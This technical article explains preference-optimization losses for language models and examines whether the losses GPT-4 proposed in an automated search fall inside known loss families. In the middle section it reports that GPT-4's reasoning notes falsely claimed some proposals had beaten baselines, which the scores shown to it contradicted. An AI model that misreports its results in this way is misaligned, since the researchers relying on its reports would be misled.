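# Whether preference losses discovered by language models fall inside known loss families

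## Preference losses and the search for new ones by a language model

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training that comes after the model has learned to predict text and answer questions. It teaches the model which of two answers people prefer. The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, the answer labeled as preferred (the chosen answer) and the other answer (the rejected answer). A preference loss is a formula that computes a single number from each pair, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of this number over all pairs. Researchers wrote the first preference losses by hand. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write them instead, and presented the results as previously unknown algorithms.

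A few months earlier, theorists had grouped the best-known hand-made losses into one family of functions. This raises the question of whether GPT-4's losses belong to families that theory already covered and, if one does not, whether the difference changes the trained model enough for the loss to count as new.

### The log-ratio margin

A language model gives every possible answer a probability. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with the logarithm of the probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (the word pieces that the model handles one at a time). They also keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model, to measure and limit how far training moves the new model away from it.

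Each preference pair therefore comes with four numbers. Write c and r for the log-probabilities that the trained model gives to the chosen and the rejected answer, and c₀ and r₀ for those of the reference model. The log-ratio margin, or margin for short, is

ρ = (c − c₀) − (r − r₀).

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −95, and after some training these become −112 and −99. Training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 8 and lowered the rejected one's by 4, so ρ = 8 − (−4) = 12. Subtracting in a different order gives the same result. Chosen minus rejected is −13 under the trained model and −25 under the reference model, and −13 − (−25) = 12. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) and the code that GPT-4 wrote both use the second order.

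The margin measures how far the model's preference has shifted since the start of preference training, so a margin of 12 does not mean that the model now favours the chosen answer. In the example, it still gives the rejected answer a higher log-probability (−99) than the chosen one (−112), and the reference model also favoured the rejected answer. One of the seven discovered losses depends on this distinction between the shift and the model's current preference.

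The other ingredient, β, comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score R, to the human choices. They then train the language model to maximize its expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far the model's distribution over answers has moved. This problem has an exact solution, and Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, start from it: the best model gives an answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(R/β). In logarithms, each answer's gain over the reference model is R/β minus a constant that is the same for all answers to the prompt. Subtract the rejected answer's gain from the chosen answer's, and the constant drops out:

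R(chosen) − R(rejected) = βρ.

So the scaled margin u = βρ can stand in for a difference between two rewards, and no one needs to train a reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the log-ratio against the reference model as an implicit reward model for this reason. In the example, with β = 0.05, u is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference because u reaches 1 at a smaller margin, 10 when β is 0.1 compared with 20 when β is 0.05.

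### Four known losses

Once u takes the place of a reward difference, choosing a preference loss comes down to choosing a function of u. Four such functions recur throughout:

- the logistic loss, L(u) = log(1 + exp(−u)), which is DPO (direct preference optimization)
- the squared loss, Q(u) = (u − 1)², which is IPO (identity preference optimization)
- the hinge loss, H(u) = max(0, 1 − u), which is SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration)
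- the exponential loss, E(u) = exp(−u)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. This model assumes that the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the reward difference, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The DPO loss L(u) is the negative logarithm of σ(u), so minimizing it fits a model to the human choices by maximum likelihood. The other three losses don't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. Tang and colleagues treat the task as binary classification, where the model predicts which of two answers the person picked, and use the standard losses for classification. They group DPO, IPO and SLiC into a family that they call generalized preference optimization (GPO).

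The exponential loss comes from AdaBoost, a classification algorithm from the 1990s. In early 2024, Tang and colleagues listed it among the classification losses that did not yet have a counterpart in preference optimization. Three of the seven discovered losses contain it.

The literature writes IPO, one of the hand-made losses, in more than one way. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) gives the formula as (ρ − 1/(2β))², and *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) gives it as (u − 1/2)². These agree up to a constant factor of 1/β² and pull every pair toward a scaled margin of 1/2, whereas the version of Tang and colleagues pulls toward 1. Halving β in the version with target 1/2 and multiplying the loss by 4 gives the version with target 1, so the difference is only one of notation. GPT-4 was given the form (ρ − 1/(2β))².

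The SLiC in the list is a simplified version of the original. *SLiC-HF* (2023) adds a second term, the ordinary loss for imitating a target text, which keeps the model near its starting point. According to the formula in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the original hinge compares only the trained model's log-probabilities, without the reference model's. Tang and colleagues drop the second term and put the scaled margin inside the hinge. Lu and colleagues do the same, and "SLiC" below means this version.

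At the start of training the two models are identical, so every margin u is 0, and the logistic, squared, hinge and exponential losses are 0.693, 1, 1 and 1. On the example pair, where u = 0.6, they are 0.437, 0.16, 0.4 and 0.549. The losses differ more at extreme margins. At u = −3, where the model has moved a long way in the wrong direction, the logistic loss is 3.05 and the hinge loss is 4, while the squared loss is 16 and the exponential loss is 20.1. Above u = 1, the hinge loss stays at zero and the squared loss rises again, while the logistic and exponential losses keep shrinking as the margin grows but never reach zero.

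### How the search worked

Lu and colleagues believed that human creativity had limited the hand-made losses and that most of the space of possible formulas was unexplored. The space is also easy to search because published methods often differ by only a few lines of code, according to Sakana AI, the company behind part of the work. So the researchers had GPT-4 write those lines in a loop.

The loop begins with a prompt that casts GPT-4 as a machine learning researcher testing loss functions and asks it to reply with a "thought" that explains the idea, a name, and the Python code. The prompt includes DPO as a worked example, fixes β at 0.05, and asks GPT-4 to maximize a score that it will receive after each attempt. It also tells GPT-4, "You are deeply familiar with binary classification losses from the literature", then asks it to be creative and to refer to earlier work. Tang and colleagues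 had built their family from the same literature, so the prompt itself made variants and blends of textbook losses likely.

GPT-4 then receives four known losses as code, each with its score: the logistic loss (7.8875), the hinge loss (7.88125), IPO (7.84) and a paired version of KTO (7.603125). KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) normally learns from single answers that people found desirable or undesirable. The paired version, which Lu and colleagues print in full, scores the two answers of a pair separately and compares each with an average over the whole batch, the group of pairs processed in one step. GPT-4 therefore sees, from the first turn, a hand-made loss that is not a function of one pair's margin.

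GPT-4 has to return a function of four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and the rejected answer under both the trained model and the reference model. Lu and colleagues describe the search as one over functions f(βρ) of the scaled margin alone, but the code allows the function to combine the four log-probabilities in any way. Because the function receives them for every pair in the batch at once, it can also compute averages and variances across pairs. Several of the discovered losses are not functions of the margin alone.

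Before any training, an automatic test runs the new function and checks, among other things, that it returns one value per input. If the function fails, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again. In the run that Lu and colleagues show, GPT-4 wrote a label-smoothing loss that averaged over the batch and returned a single number, so the test rejected it.

A loss function that passes replaces DPO in an existing training recipe. The recipe starts from a 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model, which others had already fine-tuned on example conversations. Training with the new loss updates all the parameters and goes through a public set of about 7,000 preference pairs twice, with two pairs per graphics processor at a time. All other settings, including the learning rate, the optimizer and β = 0.05, are the same as for DPO. One run takes about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100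 processors.

The trained model then answers the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test, and GPT-4, acting as judge, grades the answers from 0 to 10. The average grade is the score, which goes back to GPT-4 with a request for the next loss, and the loop repeats.

In the printed run, GPT-4 first adds a fixed offset to the margin inside DPO, which scores 7.709. It then tries the sum of logistic and hinge loss (7.738), the same sum with more weight on the logistic part (7.856), the square of the logistic loss (7.601), and a version that divides the margin by 2 (7.869). The first ten scored proposals all fall short of DPO's starting score of 7.8875. The eleventh, a logistic loss that counts half as much when the margin is negative, reaches 7.941 and becomes one of the seven.

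GPT-4's "thoughts" in that run are not always reliable. It remarked that the first proposal had beaten the hinge loss and IPO, and that the plain sum of logistic and hinge loss had slightly beaten DPO, but both remarks were false according to the scores in its prompt. The scores still seem to have guided the search. In a smaller trial on losses for classifying images, Lu and colleagues withheld the scores, and GPT-4 did worse and refined its ideas less often. They did not report the same comparison for preference losses.

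The search ran in 2024 on the version of GPT-4 then available. Sakana AI reports that Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 could also write suitable losses, and that the team chose GPT-4 to see what was feasible with a frontier model. The seven losses are a sample of what GPT-4 proposed under one prompt. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these losses don't show the limit of what a language model could propose today.

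### The seven discovered losses

Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses and catalogued the seven best. The table gives each as the code computes it, with β = 0.05, so u = 0.05ρ. L, H and E are the logistic, hinge and exponential losses from the list above. In the formulas, mean, var and std are the average, variance and standard deviation over the pairs in the batch, and abs is the absolute value. The letter w is always the weight in a blend of two losses.

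| Loss | Formula in the code | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| DBAQL (Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss) | w·L(u/0.9) + (1 − w)·E(0.9u), where w = σ(var ρ) | 7.978 |
| AQL (Adaptive Quantile Loss) | w·L(u) + (1 − w)·H(u), where w = σ(−0.05·(ρ − m)) and m = 0.5 + 0.01·(σ(mean ρ) − 0.5) | 7.953 |
| PADLL (Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss) | 0.9·L(u) if ρ ≥ 0; 0.45·L(u) if ρ < 0 | 7.941 |
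| AQFL (Adaptive Quantile Feedback Loss) | w·L(u) + (1 − w)·H(u), where w = σ(0.1·abs(ρ − a)) and a = 0.95·(std ρ)·(mean of σ(−ρ)) + 0.05·σ(mean ρ) | 7.931 |
| CELL (Combined Exponential + Logistic Loss) | 0.5·L(u) + 0.5·E(u) | 7.925 |
| LRML (Log Ratio Modulated Loss), also called DiscoPOP | (1 − w)·L(u) + w·E(u), where w = σ(ρ) | 7.916 |
| PFL (Policy Focused Loss) | 0.5·L(ρ) if the trained model gives the chosen answer the higher log-probability; 2·H(ρ) if not | 7.900 |

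Readers can check their reading of the formulas against the example pair, where ρ = 12 and u = 0.6. CELL gives 0.493, halfway between the logistic value of 0.437 and the exponential value of 0.549. PADLL gives 0.9 × 0.437 = 0.394. In LRML the weight σ(12) is almost exactly 1, so the loss is the exponential one, 0.549. PFL gives 0 because the trained model still ranks the rejected answer first, which selects the hinge branch, and the hinge loss at 12 is zero.

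All seven losses scored slightly higher than DPO on MT-Bench, by margins from 0.012 for PFL to 0.090 for DBAQL. Hugging Face's official model, trained with the same DPO formula and recipe, scored 7.810, which is 0.078 below the DPO model that Lu and colleagues trained. The same formula can thus produce two scores almost as far apart as those of DPO and the best discovered loss, and a search that keeps the top seven of a hundred results will also keep some that scored well by luck. Lu and colleagues named LRML DiscoPOP, although it was only sixth in the table, because it did well on tests held out from the search and had what they call unconventional properties.

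The formulas in the table follow the code because the equations that Lu and colleagues print beside it contain errors. One equation for LRML turns the weight 1 − σ into σ − 1, and another has the wrong sign inside the exponential, which would make the loss grow as the margin improves. The code for AQL takes the sigmoid of the average margin, but the equation averages the sigmoids. The equation for AQFL has a misplaced bracket, one for PADLL has 0.05 where the code has 0.5, and the summary formula for PFL contains a β that GPT-4 did not include. The code for DBAQL calculates a "moving quantile" but never uses it, so the quantile in the loss's name does not affect its value.

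A more consequential mismatch is that GPT-4 used the raw margin ρ somewhere in DBAQL, AQL, AQFL, LRML and PFL without first multiplying it by β. This makes no difference at β = 0.05, the only value the search tried. At any other value the loss changes shape, and Lu and colleagues warn that training might then collapse or fail to converge. They therefore replaced the bare ρ with βρ/0.05 in all five formulas and used the rewritten versions when they varied β in a later experiment.

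## What counts as a family of losses

Whether GPT-4's losses belong to a known family depends on how the family is defined, and researchers have defined it in more than one way. The disagreement goes back to how Tang and colleagues constructed their family, because some steps of their argument require convex functions and others work for any function.

### From classification to preference losses

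A binary classifier gives each case a number, and the sign of that number is the predicted class, +1 or −1. The product of the number and the true label is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The 0–1 loss counts the mistakes, but minimizing it directly is computationally intractable for many kinds of classifier. Researchers therefore choose a more convenient function f of the product and minimize its average. The four known losses all began as substitutes for the 0–1 loss.

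Tang and colleagues treat reward learning as binary classification. Each case is a pair of answers, A and B, labeled +1 if the person picked A and −1 if the person picked B. A classifier could be any function of the two answers, but RLHF needs a separate reward for each answer, so the prediction is R(A) − R(B). Multiplying the prediction by the label gives the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's, so the loss is f(R(chosen) − R(rejected)). Replacing this difference with the scaled margin u turns any classification loss f into a preference loss.

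Using a difference of rewards assumes that all the answers fit in a single ranking. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no rewards can match those preferences, because the three differences add up to zero and can't all be positive. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and attribute it to the aim of maximizing a reward.

They list six classification losses: the four already described, plus the truncated quadratic and Savage losses. The slopes and curvatures (first and second derivatives) in the table follow from the formulas.

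| Loss | f(u) | Preference method (early 2024) | Slope at u = 0 | Curvature at u = 0 | Convex everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−u)) | DPO | −1/2 | 1/4 | yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | SLiC | −1 | 0 | yes |
| Squared | (u − 1)² | IPO | −2 | 2 | yes |
| Exponential | exp(−u) | none | −1 | 1 | yes |
| Truncated quadratic | (max(0, 1 − u))² | none | −2 | 2 | yes |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(u))² | none | −1/4 | 1/8 | no |

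The truncated quadratic loss is the squared loss with its right-hand side cut off, so a pair whose scaled margin exceeds 1 costs nothing.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Tang and colleagues' Theorem 1 justifies skipping the reward model. One way to train a model is to find the reward function that minimizes the average of f over reward differences, then find the model that is optimal for that reward under the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Another is to directly find the model that minimizes the average of f(u). According to the theorem, both methods produce the same model.

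The proof is a change of variables. Any model defines a reward, which is β times the log-ratio of its probability to the reference model's, plus a constant. Any reward also defines a model that is optimal for it. Differences in the reward equal scaled margins of the corresponding model, so f is applied to the same numbers and the two averages are equal. Minimizing one therefore minimizes the other.

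Theorem 1 holds for any function f of the margin, convex or not, as long as a minimum exists. It therefore can't separate good losses from bad ones. For example, it holds for exp(u), the exponential loss reversed, which is lower when the model favors rejected answers. Learning a reward with exp(u) and then optimizing it would give the same bad model as training on exp(u) directly. The theorem also covers only global minima, and Tang and colleagues caution that arguments of this kind may fail in practice, where training goes downhill from a starting point and may stop elsewhere.

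### Three boundaries

The derivation, the table and the theorem suggest three sets of different sizes:

- the named losses, which are the six in the table
- the GPO family, which contains every f that is convex and slopes downward at zero
- the margin losses, which contain every f that depends on a pair's scaled margin and nothing else

Each set lies inside the next, except for the Savage loss. For example, an equal blend of the logistic and exponential losses is not in the table but belongs to the GPO family. The margin losses also include formulas that mix ρ and u, as several of GPT-4's do, because at a fixed β either number determines the other. The widest set still leaves out some hand-designed losses, such as paired KTO, which depends on the whole batch.

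Authors often say "GPO" without specifying which boundary of the family they mean. Tang and colleagues describe the family in their paper's abstract as one of convex functions, but in the derivation they let f be "a scalar function". They add the slope condition later because some convex functions, such as exp(u), make useless classifiers.

Lu and colleagues also use two boundaries for the GPO family. In their background section, they credit Tang and colleagues with the point that f may be "any scalar loss function", which covers all margin losses. But in their abstract, they describe the hand-made losses as convex and count non-convexity among the surprising features of DiscoPOP. The formula GPT-4 wrote for DiscoPOP was therefore already in GPO if the family includes all margin losses, but falls outside it if the family includes only convex ones.

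Later papers also divide between the broad and narrow definitions. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes DiscoPOP's search as replacing DPO's function with a generic one within Tang and colleagues' framework. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the narrow definition, in which f is convex and decreasing near the point where training starts. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) describes GPO as a study of convex losses and contrasts these with its own non-convex losses.

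*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) sets an intermediate boundary. It requires f to be quasi-convex, meaning that once the curve rises, it never falls again. The paper dismisses losses with several valleys as nonsensical. For functions of the margin, quasi-convexity admits all six named losses, including Savage, which only falls. It also admits exp(u), which only rises, so the boundary still needs a condition on direction. The full quasi-convex family extends beyond margin losses because it allows other increasing functions in place of the logarithm in the log-ratio.

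Papers apply the word "non-convex" to different functions, which can mislead here. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites Lu and colleagues' losses as evidence that non-convex losses work, and introduces SquaredPO, which is built on the non-convex function (log t)²/2, where t is the ratio of the trained model's probability for one answer to the reference model's. This function replaces the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, while the outer loss keeps DPO's logistic form. SquaredPO therefore isn't an example of a non-convex f(u). It isn't a margin loss either, because it transforms the two answers' ratios separately before subtracting them.

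### The Savage loss

The Savage loss, (1 − σ(u))², is the hard case for any definition of GPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(u) is the probability of the person's actual choice, so the loss is the squared gap between that probability and 1. The loss therefore can't exceed 1. At u = −3, it is 0.907, while the exponential loss is 20.1.

A convex function that slopes downward at zero cannot have such a ceiling, because it never dips below its tangent line at zero, which rises without limit toward the left. The slope of a convex function also never decreases from left to right, but the slope of the Savage loss falls from −0.086 at u = −3 to −0.296 at u = −0.693, then rises to −0.25 at u = 0. With s = 1 − σ(u), the second derivative of the loss is 2s²(1 − s)(2 − 3s), which is negative when s is above 2/3, or equivalently when u is below −ln 2 (about −0.693). At β = 0.05, this region includes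 any pair with a margin below about −13.9.

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, who introduced the loss in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (2008), chose this shape deliberately. They started from the statistician Savage's work on payments that induce forecasters to report honest probabilities, and argued that a classifier's loss need not be convex. Instead, the lowest expected loss that a perfect forecaster could reach must have the right curvature as a function of the true probability. They could therefore use a non-convex loss with an upper bound, which keeps a few badly misclassified cases, perhaps mislabeled ones, from dominating training. On ten public data sets with varying numbers of outliers, their method generally made fewer errors than two standard ones, AdaBoost and RealBoost. They wrote the loss as 1/(1 + exp(2v))², which becomes Tang and colleagues' version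 when u = 2v.

Tang and colleagues cite this paper but list Savage in a table of losses that they say are all convex and slope downward at zero. All of them do slope downward at zero, but Savage isn't convex. The error doesn't affect Theorem 1. Savage is a hand-designed preference loss that researchers had proposed and used to train models months before Lu and colleagues published their loss, so non-convexity alone can't make a discovered loss the first of its kind.

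Below, "GPO family" refers only to convex functions with a negative slope at zero. This excludes the Savage loss, even though the GPO table lists it. The wider set is already called margin losses, and the discussion of novelty covers whether belonging to such a wide set tells us much about a loss.

### Where the slope condition comes from

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, asked when minimizing a substitute loss leads to the same decisions as minimizing the number of mistakes. Their answer is a property called classification calibration. Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and let u be the scaled margin of A over B. The expected loss is

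p·f(u) + (1 − p)·f(−u).

A loss is calibrated if, whenever p differs from 1/2, restricting u to be zero or to have the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest attainable expected loss. The best margin then has the same sign as the majority preference.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss f is calibrated exactly when it has a negative derivative at zero. The reason is that the expected loss has slope (2p − 1)·f′(0) at u = 0. If 70% of people prefer A, this slope is 0.4 times f′(0), or −0.2 for the logistic loss, so increasing u slightly from zero lowers the expected loss. The expected loss is also convex, because it is a weighted sum of convex functions, so no negative u can give a lower value than u = 0.

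The requirement that the derivative exist at zero excludes some reasonable-looking losses. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a function that equals exp(−2u) up to zero and exp(−u) beyond it. It is convex and always decreasing, but it has a corner at zero, where the slope jumps from −2 to −1. If 60% of people prefer A, the expected loss is lowest at u = 0, so the model learns no preference even though a clear majority prefers A. The hinge loss also has a corner, but it is at u = 1 and doesn't cause this problem.

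This test works for any convex loss, but a loss can be calibrated without being convex. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of the sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(ku) for a positive constant k, an S-shaped curve that falls from 2 to 0. When 70% of people prefer A, the expected loss is 1 − 0.4·tanh(ku), which falls from 1 at u = 0 toward 0.6 as u grows and is above 1 at every negative margin. The Savage loss is also calibrated, because its expected loss is lowest where σ(u) = p, and that value of u is positive exactly when p exceeds 1/2.

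For a non-convex loss, though, a downward slope at zero does not guarantee calibration. For example, a loss curve could equal 1 at zero, slope gently downward there, and reach 0.9 at u = 5, but dip to 0 at u = −5. If 70% of people prefer A, the expected loss is 0.63 at u = 5 and 0.27 at u = −5, so ranking the minority's choice first gives the lower loss. Checking the calibration of a non-convex loss, including one proposed by a language model, therefore requires inspecting the whole curve.

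Convexity also had a computational purpose. If a classifier's output depends linearly on its parameters, a convex f makes the whole training problem convex, and methods for such problems can reliably find the global minimum. A language model's log-probabilities don't depend linearly on its parameters, so a convex f(u) doesn't make preference training convex. Convexity still provides the one-point test for calibration and ensures that the push on a pair never weakens as its margin gets worse. *DPO Unchained* (2025) uses Savage's theory to derive replacements for DPO's logistic loss, and its full title calls the convexity of that loss dispensable.

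Calibration also makes it possible to bound how many wrong decisions result from imperfect training. For DPO's logistic loss, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that the shortfall in preference alignment is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. Reducing the excess loss from 0.02 to 0.005 lowers this bound from 0.2 to 0.1. Researchers also use calibration to vet new losses. For example, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) proves that its own loss is calibrated.

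These results do not carry over directly to preference training, because the definition of calibration and the logistic bound let the prediction be any function of the prompt and the two answers, whereas a margin is a difference between two scores, one for each answer. When preferences are cyclic, no set of scores can match the majority preference on every pair, whatever the loss. Tang and colleagues conjecture that some of the theory still holds in practice when the Bradley–Terry model is roughly right, and leave the proof to future work.

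### What happens near zero

Preference training starts with every margin at zero, so the shape of f around zero governs the first steps. Tang and colleagues replace f there with the parabola that best fits it:

f(u) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·u + ½·f″(0)·u².

The constant f(0) has no effect on training. The linear term drives preference learning because f′(0) is negative, so raising the margin u lowers the loss. When f″(0) is positive, the quadratic term grows as u moves away from zero in either direction, which keeps the model near the reference. The slope condition therefore has a second use, since without a downward slope at zero, training would not start moving the margins in the right direction.

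Completing the square turns the quadratic approximation of a loss f near zero into a squared loss, so a loss with setting β behaves there like IPO with setting β·f″(0)/|f′(0)|. The ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| is 1/2 for the logistic and Savage losses, and 1 for the exponential and truncated quadratic losses. DPO uses the logistic loss, so DPO at β = 0.05 starts out like IPO at β = 0.025, which constrains the model less than IPO at β = 0.05 would. The Savage loss lies outside the GPO family, but its slope and curvature at zero are exactly half those of the logistic loss, so near zero it acts like the logistic loss at half weight.

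The approximation is close for small margins and poor for large ones. On the earlier example pair, with u = 0.6, the parabola for the logistic loss gives 0.438, and the true value is 0.437. At u = −3, it gives 3.32 against a true value of 3.05, while the parabola for the exponential loss gives 8.5 against a true value of 20.1. The hinge loss is a straight line around zero, so its parabola has no curvature to restrain the model. The restraint comes from the corner at u = 1, beyond which the hinge loss no longer pushes the margin up.

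Where the parabola no longer approximates f well, the right-hand tail of f determines how closely a loss keeps the model to the reference. Tang and colleagues distinguish losses that keep increasing a large margin, but more and more weakly (logistic, exponential and Savage), from those that stop increasing it or reduce it (hinge, truncated quadratic and squared). In their toy problem, the data always rank three answers in the same order. With β = 1, the first group of losses eventually puts all the probability on the best answer, while the second keeps the model closer to the uniform reference.

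This analysis near zero applies to any smooth margin loss, including discovered ones, whether or not the loss is convex elsewhere. A loss that curves downward at zero has a negative quadratic term, which rewards the model for moving away from the reference. A loss that slopes upward at zero starts training in the wrong direction. The slope and curvature at zero are quick to calculate for a loss written by GPT-4, and they describe the start of training better than the name of the family does.

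Even positive curvature restrains the model only on the answers in the training data, whereas the penalty in RLHF, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is computed on the model's own answers. Tang and colleagues show that the two penalties have the same gradient when the data come from the model being trained, but can differ otherwise. In one constructed example, the reference model and the data are both mixtures of three bell curves, and training can only shift the model sideways. Both penalties are zero when the shift is zero, but the quadratic penalty computed on the data has other minima, some of them far away. A model that settled in one of those would be at a local minimum of the quadratic penalty but far from the reference model.

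## Mixtures of known losses

Five of the seven discovered losses are mixtures of two textbook losses, with weights that add up to 1. CELL and DiscoPOP both mix the logistic loss L with the exponential loss E, but only CELL belongs to the GPO family. This is because CELL is a fixed mixture, with the same weights for every pair, while DiscoPOP is a margin-dependent mixture, whose weights change with the pair's margin.

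In the run that Lu and colleagues print, GPT-4 first added the logistic and hinge losses with constant weights, then switched to weights that depend on the margin. It suggested that training might benefit from more of the logistic loss early on and more of the hinge loss later. The loss function has no access to the training step, so GPT-4 treated a low margin as a sign of early training and gave the logistic loss more weight there. DiscoPOP and AQL are also margin-dependent mixtures. The other two blends, DBAQL and AQFL, take their weights from statistics of the whole batch.

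### Fixed mixtures stay in the GPO family

Take two losses f and g from the GPO family and two positive constants a and b, and let h = af + bg. Two lines show that h is in the family as well:

- h is convex. Both f and g satisfy f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y) for every t between 0 and 1, and the inequality survives multiplication by positive constants and addition.
- h slopes downward at zero, because h′(0) = a·f′(0) + b·g′(0) is a sum of two negative numbers.

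CELL is 0.5·L + 0.5·E, so it is in the GPO family. At u = 0 its slope is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.75, and its curvature is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625. The ratio of curvature to the magnitude of the slope sets how strongly a loss holds the model to the reference at the start of training. This ratio is 0.83 for CELL, compared with 0.5 for the logistic loss and 1 for the exponential loss. CELL at β = 0.05 therefore starts training like IPO at β = 0.042.

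Away from zero, CELL is, like the exponential loss, sensitive to pairs that the model gets badly wrong. At u = −3, CELL's slope is −10.5, compared with −0.95 for the logistic loss, so such a pair's gradient is about eleven times as large as it would be under DPO.

GPT-4's two constant-weight sums of logistic and hinge loss also belong to the family. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so adding it weakens the initial regularization. The ratio of curvature to absolute slope at zero is 1/6 for the plain sum and 1/3 for the version that weights the logistic loss by 2 and the hinge loss by 0.5.

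As far as Lu and colleagues knew, no one had trained a language model with CELL before, but it fit within existing theory. Tang and colleagues wrote that any convex loss other than the logistic, hinge and squared losses would give a preference loss not in the literature at the time. Because a mixture of convex losses is also convex, there are infinitely many such losses, one for every choice of weights.

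Fixed mixing has since become routine. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a standard tool for preference training, accepts a list of losses and their weights. The example in its manual is MPO (Mixed Preference Optimization), which combines DPO (weight 0.8), a classifier-style loss called BCO (weight 0.2), and ordinary imitation of the chosen answer (weight 1). MPO is a fixed mixture but lies outside the GPO family, because BCO scores the two answers separately and imitation ignores the rejected answer. The closure result applies only when both parts belong to the family. Otherwise, even a mixture of two margin losses can fall outside it. For example, an equal blend of the logistic loss and the non-convex Savage loss is concave at every u below about −1.8.

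### DiscoPOP's slope at zero

DiscoPOP is

f(u) = (1 − w)·L(u) + w·E(u), with w = σ(u/0.05).

At β = 0.05 the weight w is σ(ρ), as in GPT-4's code. The weight follows the sign of the log-ratios, although a comment in the code describes it as following their "magnitudes". It is almost 0 at a margin of −10 and almost 1 at +10. Lu and colleagues plot the gradient of this function but do not derive a formula for it. The derivatives and numbers below come from differentiating the code's formula.

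With constant weights, the slope of a blend is the same blend of the two slopes. When w changes with u, the product rule adds a term:

f′ = (1 − w)·L′ + w·E′ + w′·(E − L).

The first two terms are always negative because both known losses fall everywhere. The last term is always positive because both its factors are positive. The factor w′ = 20·w(1 − w) is positive because the sigmoid rises. The factor E − L is positive because, with x = exp(−u), E is x and L is log(1 + x), which is smaller than x for every positive x. As the margin grows, DiscoPOP shifts weight from L to the higher curve E, which pushes the loss up even though both curves are falling.

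At u = 0, w is 1/2 and w′ is 5, while E − L is 1 − 0.693 = 0.307. The slope is therefore

f′(0) = 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1) + 5 × 0.307 = −0.75 + 1.53 = +0.78.

The corresponding slope for DPO is −0.5. For the curvature, differentiating again gives

f″ = (1 − w)·L″ + w·E″ + 2w′·(E′ − L′) + w″·(E − L).

The sigmoid has no curvature at its midpoint, so the last term is zero at u = 0. The other terms sum to 0.125 + 0.5 + 10 × (−0.5) = −4.375, compared with +0.25 for DPO.

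Both signs are the opposite of what the GPO family requires, so when the margin is near zero, DiscoPOP favors the rejected answer and rewards the model for moving away from the reference. On the first training step, when every margin is zero, the gradient is exactly −1.57 times DPO's. The AdamW optimizer rescales gradients, so the first step is about as long as DPO's but in the opposite direction.

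### The dip

The wrong-way slope occurs only in a narrow range of margins. The table gives DiscoPOP's slope across that range at β = 0.05, with DPO's slope for comparison.

| Margin ρ | Weight w on the exponential loss | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.974 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.829 | −0.51 | −0.56 |
| −2.37 | 0.085 | 0.786 | 0 | −0.53 |
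| −1 | 0.269 | 0.808 | +0.65 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.847 | +0.78 | −0.50 |
| 1.44 | 0.808 | 0.878 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.777 | −0.75 | −0.44 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.549 | −0.55 | −0.35 |

In the table, the loss falls until the margin reaches −2.37, rises to a peak at 1.44 and then keeps falling. It does not drop below its value at −2.37 until the margin reaches about 4.8. DiscoPOP is still a margin loss, but this shape is neither convex nor quasi-convex, so it lies outside both the narrow and the intermediate boundaries.

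Lu and colleagues report the same two turning points, −2.3714 and 1.44012, but label them as values of the scaled margin βρ. They report a loss of 0.786 at the first point, but their formula gives 2.46 at βρ = −2.3714. The two numbers are values of βρ/0.05, which equals ρ when β = 0.05. The turning points in βρ are −0.119 and 0.072.

They also describe the loss as having "negative gradients" at ρ = 0 and call this surprising. Every loss in the GPO family has a negative gradient there, but DiscoPOP's is positive. The phrase may refer to the direction in which the margin moves, which is opposite in sign to the gradient. The formula does show that the loss is non-convex, as they claim. Sakana AI lists non-convexity first among the loss's interesting features.

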